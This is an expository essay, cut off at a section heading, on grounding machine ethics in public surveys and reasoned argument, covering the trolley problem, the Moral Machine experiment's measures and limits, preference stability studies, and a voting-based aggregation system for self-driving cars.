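# Public surveys and reasoned argument as grounds for machine ethics

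## Verdicts, preferences and reasons

Machine ethics is a field of research that aims to give machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the ethical problems they encounter. It differs from the ethics of using machines, which treats the machine as a tool and holds its user wholly responsible. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, a 2011 collection of essays, illustrate the difference with vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary one around the room, while a Roomba moves on its own. When nobody steers a machine, any care its job requires must already be built into it.

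That care can be mundane. A cash machine must make it hard for the wrong person to collect the money, limit the damage when that happens anyway, and protect the customer's privacy while staying easy to use. Its designers can manage this because they can anticipate nearly everything the machine will do. A robot that looks after elderly people is harder to design because it will meet situations its designers did not foresee. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video in which a simple reminder robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, asks to see the empty pillbox and then lectures her about taking it, while a relative watches over the internet. Nothing in the video indicates that she knows about the relative. The robot only sets and gives reminders, yet it already raises questions about privacy and about how to treat a competent adult.

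The philosopher James Moor, whose essay opens the collection, distinguishes two ways of putting ethics into a machine. The designers of an implicit ethical agent, such as an autopilot, constrain its behaviour according to ethical principles, but the program does not contain those principles. An explicit ethical agent would work more like a chess program. It would represent the situation, list the available actions and assess each by some ethical theory. The second approach is far more ambitious, but in both cases somebody has to supply the ethical content before the machine goes to work.

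### Deciding before the crash

A driver startled by a deer may swerve into oncoming traffic and kill a family, and a prosecutor will probably not charge the driver, because a split-second reaction involves no forethought or malice. The programmer of a self-driving car does not have this excuse. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, points out that programmers make the same life-and-death decisions at a desk, with no real time pressure, and so have a responsibility to decide better than a frightened driver would.

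Programmers may write a cost function, a formula that assigns an expected cost to each available manoeuvre so that the car can choose the one with the lowest cost. Somebody has to choose those costs. Suppose that a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them wears a helmet. If the formula counts only expected deaths, the car hits the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. This penalises the rider who took precautions and may discourage others from wearing helmets. The programmer cannot determine by measurement how to weigh expected deaths against this unfairness. As Lin puts it, people have to stipulate such values because they cannot discover them through science or engineering.

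The car should often simply brake or hand control back to the human, as an engineer may well suggest. But on a wet road, or with a truck close behind, hard braking can be the more dangerous move. Handing over control can also fail, because some simulator experiments that Lin cites suggest that a distracted driver needs up to 40 seconds to regain a grasp of the situation, and a typical accident allows one or two. Anyone who adopts a rule of always braking has also decided in advance who will bear the harm when braking makes things worse.

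Nobody knows how often drivers face moral dilemmas in crashes. Drivers who die cannot report whether they faced one, and survivors may not have noticed that they did. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues make this point in *The Moral Machine experiment*, their 2018 report of a very large online survey about such crashes, and argue that people need to agree beforehand on how to resolve these cases, however rare they are. That seems right, although rarity does affect how much effort the problem deserves. A car in such a crash will do something whether or not anyone thought about it beforehand. The remaining alternative is to follow Anderson and Anderson, who call it unwise to build autonomous machines for areas where ethicists disagree. Taken strictly, that advice would keep self-driving cars off the road for as long as ethicists disagree about crashes.

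### The tram driver and the judge

The best-known dilemma of this kind is much older than the self-driving car. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working onto a track where there is one man. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each could save five lives by sacrificing one, yet most people say that the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled by the idea of the judge framing an innocent man. The puzzle of explaining this difference became known as the trolley problem.

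"Steer" and "do not frame him" are **verdicts**, answers to what should be done in a particular case, without the grounds for them. People can be very sure of their verdicts and have little idea of the grounds. Foot wrote that we have strong intuitions about certain cases but do not easily see the principles involved.

A **moral preference** is a tendency in a person's or group's verdicts across cases, and it need not reflect a liking. Someone who spares the younger party in nine crashes out of ten has a moral preference for sparing the young, even if the pattern would surprise and embarrass them. Identifying a preference requires many verdicts, because any single verdict fits many patterns.

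A **reason** is a consideration that counts for or against an act and that people can state, weigh and challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke. That it is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, the joke should go untold, but its being funny is still a reason to tell it. In one of Lin's crash cases, a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman, and will kill both if it does not swerve. The girl has most of her life ahead of her, which looks like a reason to spare her. But the professional code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers commits its members not to discriminate by age. Lin doubts that age is a legitimate ground at all in such a case, and so challenges the reason itself rather than arguing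 that something else outweighs it.

Philosophers distinguish reasons that favour an act from the reasons for which someone actually does it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a corrupt finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks. The tax will reduce childhood obesity, which is a reason in its favour but not her reason for introducing it. If a journalist asks why she introduced it, she will presumably mention obesity. Her answer would be a **stated reason**, the reason a person gives for a verdict, whether or not it produced the verdict. The two can also differ when people are not corrupt, because they may be wrong about what moved them.

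A **principle** is a general rule about which features of cases matter and what follows from them. The tram driver and the judge show what principles are for and how hard it is to infer them from verdicts. One candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers had used in arguments about abortion. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. The driver does not aim at anyone's death. If the man on the track survived, the driver would not then try to kill him. The judge's plan, however, fails unless his victim dies. So the doctrine permits the driver to steer but forbids the judge's plan.

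Foot had once found the arguments for this doctrine conclusive, but she proposed a different rule. She distinguished negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them, and held that negative duties are in general stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge can avoid injuring anyone, and his duty to help does not permit him to injure one person in order to aid others.

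Double effect and Foot's rule give the same verdicts on the driver and the judge, but they disagree about other cases. Suppose a rescuer can save five people only by doing something that kills a bystander as a side effect. Double effect may allow this, because the rescuer does not aim at the death, while Foot's rule counts it as an injury done to bring aid. A machine that had to act in the rescuer's place would need the right principle, which cannot be identified from agreement about the driver and the judge, however many people agree.

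### What people think and what should be done

A good enough survey can establish the descriptive claim that most people would spare the child, but the claim that the car should spare the child is normative. To get from the first claim to the second, a designer needs a further premise, perhaps that a car on public roads should do what most of the public would have it do. That premise is also normative, and the survey cannot establish it. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that public preferences need not be the primary arbiter of policy, though they also think that people will refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant.

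People's judgments may still be relevant. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight accepts that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, and concludes from this that there is little choice but to justify principles by some appeal to human judgment. The dispute is then about which judgments to use and how to use them.

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed relying on **considered judgments**, which are moral judgments that someone makes with relevant knowledge, time to reflect and an effort to avoid bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sums up his conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. The person should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also discarded judgments that people make hesitantly. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, objected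 that a hesitant judgment may well be rejected on later reflection but should not be excluded from the start.

A considered judgment can concern a single case or something as broad as the wrongness of religious persecution, so the term only partly overlaps with "verdict". Being calm, informed and disinterested removes some familiar sources of error, but a person who meets these conditions can still be badly wrong, and confident about it. A verdict that someone gives in two seconds on a phone may or may not meet the conditions.

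### Three people who say "stay"

Awad and colleagues ran their survey on a website, the Moral Machine, which showed visitors pictures of unavoidable accidents and asked them to click on the outcome they preferred. In one scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside.

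Suppose three visitors all click on "stay", each for only one reason. The first does so because the pedestrians broke the law, and the second because there is a child in the car. The third has no view about either group but thinks that a car should not redirect a danger from some people to others.

Now change the signal, so that the pedestrians are crossing lawfully. The visitor who blamed them has lost the reason for the verdict, and must find another or reconsider. The other two have lost nothing. Different changes catch different people:

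| The case | "They broke the law" | "There is a child in the car" | "The car should not intervene" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| The pedestrians cross lawfully | Reason gone | Stay | Stay |
| A second man sits in the boy's place | Stay | Reason gone | Stay |
| A barrier lies ahead: staying on course kills the passengers, swerving kills the pedestrians | Swerve | Swerve | Stay |

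In the original case, all three respondents gave the same answer. A designer who took this as unanimous support for letting the car continue would be wrong about the barrier case, where two of the three want it to swerve.

A survey can do better than this by varying the cases, as the Moral Machine did. Over enough crashes with different signals, ages and car paths, the three visitors' answers would form different patterns, and an analyst could tell the visitors apart without questioning them. That would recover their moral preferences, but not the reasons behind them. Someone might consistently prefer to spare people who cross lawfully because they think those who break a rule should carry the risk they created, or because they think protecting lawful pedestrians encourages everyone to obey the signal. These reasons can support different verdicts when someone crosses on red because the signal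 is faulty and never changes. That person is hardly to blame, though a car that reads only the signal would treat the case as jaywalking.

A stated reason also gives other people something to argue with. A critic can object to the visitor who cited the law that crossing on red is a minor offence and that death is a grossly disproportionate penalty for it. The visitor might reply that nobody is punishing the pedestrians and that somebody will die whatever the car does. The exchange may end in a better reason, a changed verdict or a stand-off. If the visitor only clicks on an outcome, critics have no reasoning to dispute, and families of the dead who ask why the car did what it did get no explanation.

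The designer still has to write some rule for the machine before the brakes fail. Can enough answers like these three justify what the machine does, can only arguments do that, or are both needed?

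## How a dilemma survey measures moral preferences

Awad and colleagues opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016. By the end of 2017, about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions on it. A conventional survey can establish whether people would rather save more lives, or younger ones, but the team wanted to study nine features at once and compare the results between countries. They needed this much data because each feature they added to a dilemma multiplied the combinations they had to test.

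### Thirteen accidents

Visitors judged 13 accidents per session, each time answering the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Each of the two groups at risk had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included babies, doctors, athletes, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Visitors could open a written description if they couldn't tell from the picture who was who.

Respondents could not abstain, and the car could never slow down and stop safely. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues explain in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020) that they deliberately omitted the option of a safe stop so that nobody could escape the dilemma by choosing a completely satisfying outcome.

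An algorithm generated the accidents. Twelve of the 13 tested age, gender, fitness, social status, the number of characters, and whether the characters were humans or pets, with two accidents for each feature. In these twelve, the algorithm also randomly set which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car or both were on foot, and whether the pedestrians were crossing lawfully. The remaining accident was entirely random. Since there were about 26 million possible accidents, hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

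The random assignment lets an analyst estimate the separate effects of age and the crossing signal. If the children had usually crossed on green and the old people on red, a respondent who cared only about the signal would have appeared to favour children. The algorithm set the signal without regard to age, so the two features vary independently over many accidents.

### From clicks to an average effect

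The measure that Awad and colleagues report is the **average marginal component effect** (AMCE). It is the change in a group's probability of survival when one of its attributes changes, averaged over all the others. It comes from conjoint analysis, a technique for inferring how much each feature of an option matters from people's choices between whole options. For age, it is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = \sum_{z} \big[\Pr(\text{survives} \mid \text{young}, z) - \Pr(\text{survives} \mid \text{old}, z)\big]\; p(z)$$

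Here *z* is one combination of all the other features, such as two pedestrians crossing on red in front of a car that will hit them unless it swerves. The term *p(z)* is the share of accidents with this combination. For each combination, the analyst subtracts the old group's chance of survival from the young group's. The AMCE is the average of these differences, weighted by *p(z)*.

The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means that the young group's chance of survival was 0.49 higher than the old group's. When a young group faces an old one and one of them must die, their chances of survival add up to 1, so the young survive in (1 + 0.49) / 2, or 74.5%, of choices and the old in 25.5%. The 0.49 is therefore neither the share of respondents who favoured the young nor the share of choices in which the young survived. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split, and 1 would mean that everybody spared the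 young every time.

Very different populations can produce the same 0.49:

| Population | Choices that spare the young | People who spare the young in both of two accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans the same way, sparing the young 74.5% of the time | 74.5% | 55.5% |
| 49% always spare the young, and 51% choose at random | 74.5% | 61.8% |
| 74.5% always spare the young, and 25.5% always spare the old | 74.5% | 74.5% |

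A designer should care which of these populations is real. Suppose a car always spares the young. If about half the public wants this and the other half has no view, nobody objects to that rule, but if a quarter of the public would always spare the old, the car acts against their convictions in every such crash. The AMCE is identical in both cases. Comparing each person's answers across accidents could tell the populations apart, as the last column shows, and every full session contained two accidents about age. Awad and colleagues published the individual decisions under anonymous identifiers, so other researchers can look for such patterns.

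The AMCE also depends on which accidents the researchers chose to show. Suppose every respondent spares whoever is crossing lawfully, and spares the young only when the signal does not decide the matter. If the signal decides 51% of the accidents, and the young are crossing lawfully in half of those, respondents spare the young in 74.5% of accidents, and the AMCE for age is again 0.49. If the signal decided 80% of accidents instead, the same respondents would spare the young in 60%, and the AMCE would fall to 0.20. Real respondents did not all follow this rule, because the signal had a weaker effect than age did. But the example shows why nobody can copy an AMCE into a car's software as a fixed weight that people attach to youth. It is an average over a particular set of accidents, and accidents on real roads will have a different mix of features.

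### What the respondents preferred

Worldwide, respondents most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. They had a moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who crossed lawfully, and weaker ones for sparing people of higher status, fit people and women. Their weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course.

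Awad and colleagues also ranked individual characters by how often respondents spared them compared with an ordinary adult. The baby, girl, boy and pregnant woman ranked highest. Old men and old women ranked below the homeless person and only just above the dog, and the criminal ranked below the dog.

A subgroup of 492,921 respondents answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. These characteristics made little difference to the results, and none reversed a preference. Men and women both preferred to spare female characters, for instance, though the preference was weaker among men.

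Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, described each by its nine AMCEs, and used a clustering procedure that repeatedly merges the most similar groups. This produced three clusters:

- A Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
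- A Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also cared more about sparing women and fit people, and less about sparing humans over pets. The preference for lawful pedestrians was about equally strong in all three clusters.

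Some of the variation correlates with other differences between the countries. Respondents in individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the larger group, while those in collectivistic cultures had a weaker preference for saving the young. Respondents in countries that were poorer or had weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed on red. Respondents in countries with more unequal incomes distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. These are correlations between national averages, and Awad and colleagues do not claim to have found their causes.

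The estimates for small countries are imprecise. If 101 people each finish one session, their country's age effect is estimated from about 200 choices and could be off by roughly 0.12 in either direction by chance alone. That error is large because most country estimates in the study lie between about 0.4 and 0.6. The broad clusters of countries deserve more confidence than any one small country's position, because they resemble a cultural map that other researchers had already drawn from surveys of values.

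The differences between countries are also mostly of degree. In their 2020 article, Awad and colleagues suggest that cars which put jaywalkers at a disadvantage might be well received in the Netherlands and Singapore but anger people in the United States, Sweden and Britain. Their evidence for this is thin, because respondents in all five countries preferred to spare pedestrians who cross legally, though in some the preference was weaker than the world average.

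### Who answered

The estimate of the age effect is based on 35.2 million choices and has a standard error of 0.0008, which measures only chance error. If the website attracted an unusual set of people, adding more of the same people would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

Anyone who came across the website could take part, and most of those who gave their details were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Only 27% were women. Awad and colleagues tested how much this skew affected the results by reweighting their American respondents to match the age, gender, income and education of the American population. The ranking and direction of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians.

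That is reassuring about those four characteristics, but reweighting cannot correct for anything the researchers did not record. People who share crash dilemmas online may differ from their neighbours in ways unrelated to income or schooling. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word. They add that the sample probably resembles the technically minded people who will buy driverless cars first. That resemblance would be useful for forecasting sales, but it is less useful for deciding whom a car may hit, since the pedestrians in its path will come from the whole population.

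Details of presentation seem to have mattered little. The estimates were stable regardless of which side of the screen an outcome appeared on or when in the session an accident was shown. Respondents who opened the written descriptions showed larger effects than those who relied on the pictures, so unclear drawings probably weakened the measured preferences a little.

### An option to treat people equally

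The strong preference for sparing the young is the most awkward of the main findings, because Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had said in 2017 that distinctions by age should be prohibited. Respondents who agreed with the commission had no way to express that view, because every accident scenario about age made them choose whether the younger group or the older one would die.

The psychologists Bigman and Gray therefore asked about policies directly. For example, they asked whether self-driving cars should be programmed to kill children and save elderly people, to kill elderly people and save children, or to treat the lives of both equally. They asked eight questions of this form, one for each of the Moral Machine's features except the distinction between humans and pets. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the questions, and about 80% chose it for age.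 The exception was the question about saving many people rather than few, where about 40% still preferred equal treatment, according to Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. That paper lists samples of 2,352, 843 and 993 people, from the United States and Britain.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, point out that Moral Machine users could have expressed indifference to age by ignoring it. If millions of them had done so, the age effect would have been near zero. They concede that no individual could say explicitly that age should not count.

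Some arithmetic extends their argument. If 80% of Moral Machine users had ignored age and the other 20% had always spared the young, the young would have survived in 60% of choices. That gives an AMCE of 0.20, less than half the measured value. So either the two surveys reached very different people, or many people endorse equal treatment as a policy and still favour the young when choosing between two particular groups. If the second explanation is right, neither result is wrong, because the surveys measured verdicts on different questions.

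Awad and colleagues also object to the wording. Both of the unequal options contain the word "kill", and the equal option does not. Bigman and Gray could just as accurately have described the equal option as letting the car kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. They ran a second study with wording somewhere between these extremes, and for half of the questions the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. Even a 27-point fall would have left a share of 80% at 53%, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole result.

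The reply contains further evidence from the Moral Machine. After finishing their 13 accidents, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and leaving it in the middle meant equal treatment. Awad and colleagues analysed the settings of 585,531 users. Equal treatment was the most common setting for the four weakest preferences, but not for the four strongest, which were for sparing humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing lawfully. Users' responses clearly differed between the two methods only on social status, where they had tended to spare high-status characters in the accidents but asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

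The sliders avoid the loaded wording, but each one started at a position that the website had estimated from the user's own choices, and people who adjust a number from a given starting point often end up too close to it. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, and the results look much the same when Awad and colleagues count only the sliders that a user moved. The starting positions could still have affected these results, because a person can move a slider and still stop too close to where it began. A fairer test would start the sliders in the middle, or at random, and show them to some people before the accidents.

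The result for social status is harder to dismiss, because users moved away from the starting positions even though these pulled them towards their earlier choices. Awad and colleagues read the choices as an implicit bias against low-status victims and think people would be unhappy to see a car act on it. People who have this moral preference reject it when asked directly, which a designer could not learn from the AMCE alone.

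### Certain deaths and small risks

Every Moral Machine accident has a known result. For example, it is certain that the person ahead is a child and that staying on course will kill her. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic and say they made them to keep the project tractable. Their 2020 article adds a better defence, that simple cases isolate general preferences. A realistic crash has so many contributing factors that an answer to it would reveal little about any other crash.

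Designers have difficulty using the survey answers because a real car rarely selects a victim. Instead, it decides how much room to leave a cyclist when there is a truck on the other side, which shifts a small risk from one person to another. Awad and colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem. To illustrate it, they suppose that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for driverless cars would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and five cyclists, and another would reduce them to one passenger and 19 cyclists. Since 20 people die under either program, a preference for saving more lives does not help a designer choose between them.

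A preference for pedestrians over passengers in a single crash does not settle the choice either. Someone might object to the second program because nearly all of its benefit goes to the people who own the cars, while cyclists are hardly safer. This objection is about how a policy distributes risk, which a picture of one accident cannot show. A designer who applies answers about certain deaths to small risks has to assume that people's preferences scale down with the probabilities. A person who would spare a child rather than an adult may not agree that an adult should bear slightly more risk on every journey because the car classifies a figure by the road as probably a child.

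In a 2017 driving-simulator study listed by Takaguchi and colleagues, Wintersberger and colleagues varied the chances of survival and found that this influenced the choices of 40 participants in Germany. People who imagined themselves in the car were more willing to choose the altruistic option when their own chances were better. The sample is too small to establish how strong this effect is, but the result suggests that answers about certain death do not carry over unchanged to cases where death is uncertain. Awad and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their own data, and say that the responses are not sufficient on their own to inform how cars are programmed.

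### The car people would buy

People's answers also depend on whose car it is. In 2016, Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed 1,928 Americans in a series of studies. According to Takaguchi and colleagues, three quarters of participants said that driverless cars should be programmed to minimise the number of victims. Support weakened but did not disappear when participants imagined a family member in the vehicle. Few were willing to buy such a car, and thinking of their families made them even more reluctant. A later survey of 580 people in China found that respondents would pay more for a car that protects its occupants.

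Critics of dilemma surveys often say that stated preferences differ from what people actually do. Awad and colleagues reply that drivers' behaviour is irrelevant because they want to know what people think is best when they have time to reflect. This is a good answer for reflexes but not for purchases, since people choose a car at leisure, often after weeks of comparison. Bonnefon's participants also had time to reflect, both when they judged which car was more moral and when they said which they would buy.

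Someone can consistently think that every car should minimise deaths and not want to own one that does, much as people can support a tax and hope to avoid it. Willingness to buy such a car affects how many lives a rule would save, even though it is not a judgment about what a car should do. Takaguchi and colleagues call the resulting problem the utility paradox.

Suppose that 100 people a year die when humans do all the driving, and that driverless cars would cut deaths by 90%. If everyone switches, 10 people die. If an unpopular crash rule persuades a fifth of drivers to keep their old cars, those cars cause about 20 deaths and the driverless cars cause eight. Even if the rule halved the deaths from driverless cars, the total would be 24, more than twice as many as if everyone had switched without the rule.

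Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan about hypothetical cars that would save the most people, cars that would save their occupants and cars that would save pedestrians. Most British respondents wanted to buy a car that would save either the most lives or their own family. Japanese respondents preferred one that would save pedestrians, which does not fit the claim that everyone approves of sacrifice but buys a car that protects its occupants. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a car if the rule for whom it saves was compulsory than if they could choose the rule. These were convenience samples of online workers imagining purchases ten years ahead, so the difference between the countries needs confirmation from better samples.

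### Asking the same question again

Nearly all of these surveys question each respondent in a single session. A designer who uses them assumes that respondents would give the same answers a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this assumption with choices about kidneys (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024).

Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They did this for 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. Boerstler and colleagues designed three of the six to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. In one of the divisive pairs, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had one elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20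 years, had waited three and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant.

The researchers defined stability as the share of a participant's answers to a pair that matched their more frequent one. Someone who chose Patient A in eight of ten sessions was 80% stable. Nobody can score below 50%, and a person who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average.

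Stability was around 99% for the obvious pairs. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, it was between 86% and 88% for the three divisive pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 participants, it was about 90% for the only pair that really divided them. So participants departed from their usual answer on divisive pairs in roughly 10% to 14% of cases, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 participants in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

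Even at these seemingly low rates, a person who is 86% stable will give different answers on two randomly chosen days about 24% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who used dilemmas closer to the trolley problem and found that 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the wavering, because participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, they averaged 13.7 seconds on the unusual answers and 9.1 on the usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that people wavered more when the two patients scored nearly the same by those weights. Some of the wavering may therefore be indifference, since a person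 with no preference between two patients can pick either without changing their mind.

The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agree with themselves so little more than with strangers. The true gap is probably wider, because each single-session model was fitted to only about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions. Even for an artificial respondent who followed fixed rules, models of separate sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. The 80% should therefore be compared with 89%, which still leaves a real difference.

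Both studies were small and lost many participants, and nobody in them had anything at stake. They also concern kidneys, and drivers and doctors might be steadier or less steady. Still, the results suggest that wavering is a bigger problem for some uses of a survey than for others. When thousands of people waver independently, most of the wavering cancels out in the average, so it is unlikely to have created an effect as large as the one for age. Close results are less reliable. Participants favoured Patient A in the divisive pair by 52.9% to 47.1%, which is too small a margin to justify allocating kidneys. The risk is also greater for a system that models each respondent separately, such as the voting system later built on the Moral Machine data.

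Wavering also affects how researchers choose their questions. In **active learning**, a computer selects each new question based on the answers so far, to learn as much as possible from a few questions. This usually means asking about close calls, because an obvious case reveals little about where a person draws the line. People's answers are also least stable in these cases.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) name three assumptions behind the method: people's preferences don't change while they answer, their answers contain limited noise, and the computer fits the right kind of rule to those answers. The last assumption fails if, for example, the computer adds up points for each feature but the person cares about a patient's dependents only when the patient is young.

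They simulated respondents who broke these assumptions and compared active learning with randomly chosen questions. When a respondent's preferences changed drastically partway through and the cases had ten features, active learning did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it kept relying on answers that no longer held. With five features, the better of two active methods recovered within 20 questions. That method also worked well when respondents had fixed weights and occasionally made mistakes in close cases, but it lost most of its advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next.

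Simulated respondents have whatever flaws their designers give them, so tests on people matter more. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, recruited online workers to compare policies for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their method allows for some inconsistency and lets people answer that they are indifferent. Each of the 193 participants answered one set of questions selected by the method and one random set, then chose between the policies that the two sets led to. The selected questions outperformed the random ones by 21%. The experiment shows that the method can work despite slips, but because participants did everything in a single sitting, it could not detect people who would have answered differently the following week.

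### Telling people what the law says

People may also change their answers for a reason that survey designers can control. In the 2019 study *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, Huang gave 952 American adults a story about a driverless car with an artificial pilot called Charlie. The car swerves to avoid a tree that falls into the road, which puts it on course to hit two cyclists. Charlie could carry on and seriously injure both, but chooses to swerve again into a ditch and seriously injure the car's owner, who is sitting in the back.

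Before respondents learned what Charlie did, Huang told each of them one of three things about the law, chosen at random. Respondents then said whether Charlie's decision was morally prohibited, permissible or required.

| What respondents read about the law | Prohibited | Permissible | Required | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car must give priority to its own passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% | 311 |
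| The car must minimise casualties without favouring its passengers | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 331 |
| The law says nothing about this situation | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% | 310 |

The crash and the decision were the same for everyone, but people who had read that the law required the sacrifice were 14 percentage points more likely to think that morality required it than people who had read the opposite. They were also less likely to think that morality prohibited it.

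Huang notes that respondents also had to pass a comprehension question about the law, and that some may have taken this as a hint about the answer he wanted. But they could easily have resisted the hint, since he asked them about morality and the story made it clear that Charlie could break the law. Respondents could also have had good reasons for the shift. If the law requires cars to protect their passengers, the owner may have relied on it when buying the car, and sacrificing the owner then breaks an expectation the law created. The experiment cannot distinguish people who reasoned this way from people who simply took the law as a sign of what is normal.

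The Moral Machine did not describe any law beyond the pedestrian signal, so users had to assume the rest, presumably from the traffic laws they lived under. This may partly explain why people in different countries differ in how they judge pedestrians who cross on red. The influence of existing law also complicates any plan to survey the public before legislating. Huang warns of a feedback loop in which a law changes the moral judgments that people later cite in its favour. If a government required cars to minimise casualties, a survey a few years later would probably find more support for the rule than before, partly because of the rule itself.

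## From survey answers to a machine's choice by voting

A car whose brakes have failed has no time to go through millions of survey answers, and it will probably face a crash that no respondent judged. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) deal with both problems by predicting how each Moral Machine user would vote on any crash and combining the predictions in advance. Combining many people's verdicts or preferences into one is called **aggregation**. They intend their system only for cases where there is no technical solution and the law does not determine what the car should do.

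### From 18 million choices to 23 weights

The system starts from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 users, about 14 each. It describes each outcome by a list of 23 numbers, *x*. Twenty are counts of the characters who would die, one for each type of character, such as girls or male athletes, and another is the total. The remaining two record whether the victims are in the car or on foot, and whether they are crossing lawfully.

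Each voter *i* gets a list of 23 weights, written β with the subscript *i*. Multiplying each number in *x* by its weight and adding the results gives that voter's score for the outcome. Someone who is especially unwilling to sacrifice girls has a low weight on the number of girls. Since people do not answer with perfect consistency, the model adds random noise to each score and assumes that the voter picks whichever outcome then scores higher:

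$$U_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x + \text{noise}, \qquad \Pr(i \text{ chooses } x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the voter is equally likely to choose either outcome. If they differ by 1, the voter chooses the higher-scoring outcome 84% of the time. To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

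The next step replaces 1.3 million lists of weights with their average:

$$\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i$$

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that these weights bring the combined model's scores as close as possible to the average of the voters' scores. The average weights are calculated before the car leaves the factory, so in the crash the car only has to use them to score each available outcome and choose the one with the highest score.

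### Why the choice of voting rule drops out

Comparing a few sums does not look much like an election, which would also need a voting rule. Different rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. Plurality, for example, counts only first places, while the Borda count gives an option a point for each option ranked below it.

Noothigattu and colleagues show that their car does not need to choose between such voting rules. They treat the averaged model as an imaginary electorate whose members rank the outcomes differently because of the noise. Option A **swap-dominates** option B if every ranking that places A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. With a third option C, for instance, "A, C, B" must be at least as common as "B, C, A", and likewise for the other pairs. A rule that elected B and rejected A from such ballots would be very odd, because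 it would have to favour some option by name or penalise an option for gaining support.

In the averaged model, the outcome with the highest score swap-dominates all the others, so it is a winner under every common voting rule. With the Borda count, the choice also stays the same if some of the losing options become unavailable. But the model's imaginary voters all share the average weights and differ only by noise. Real voters have different weights, and the theorem does not guarantee that an election among them would have the same winner.

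### How faithful the system is to its voters

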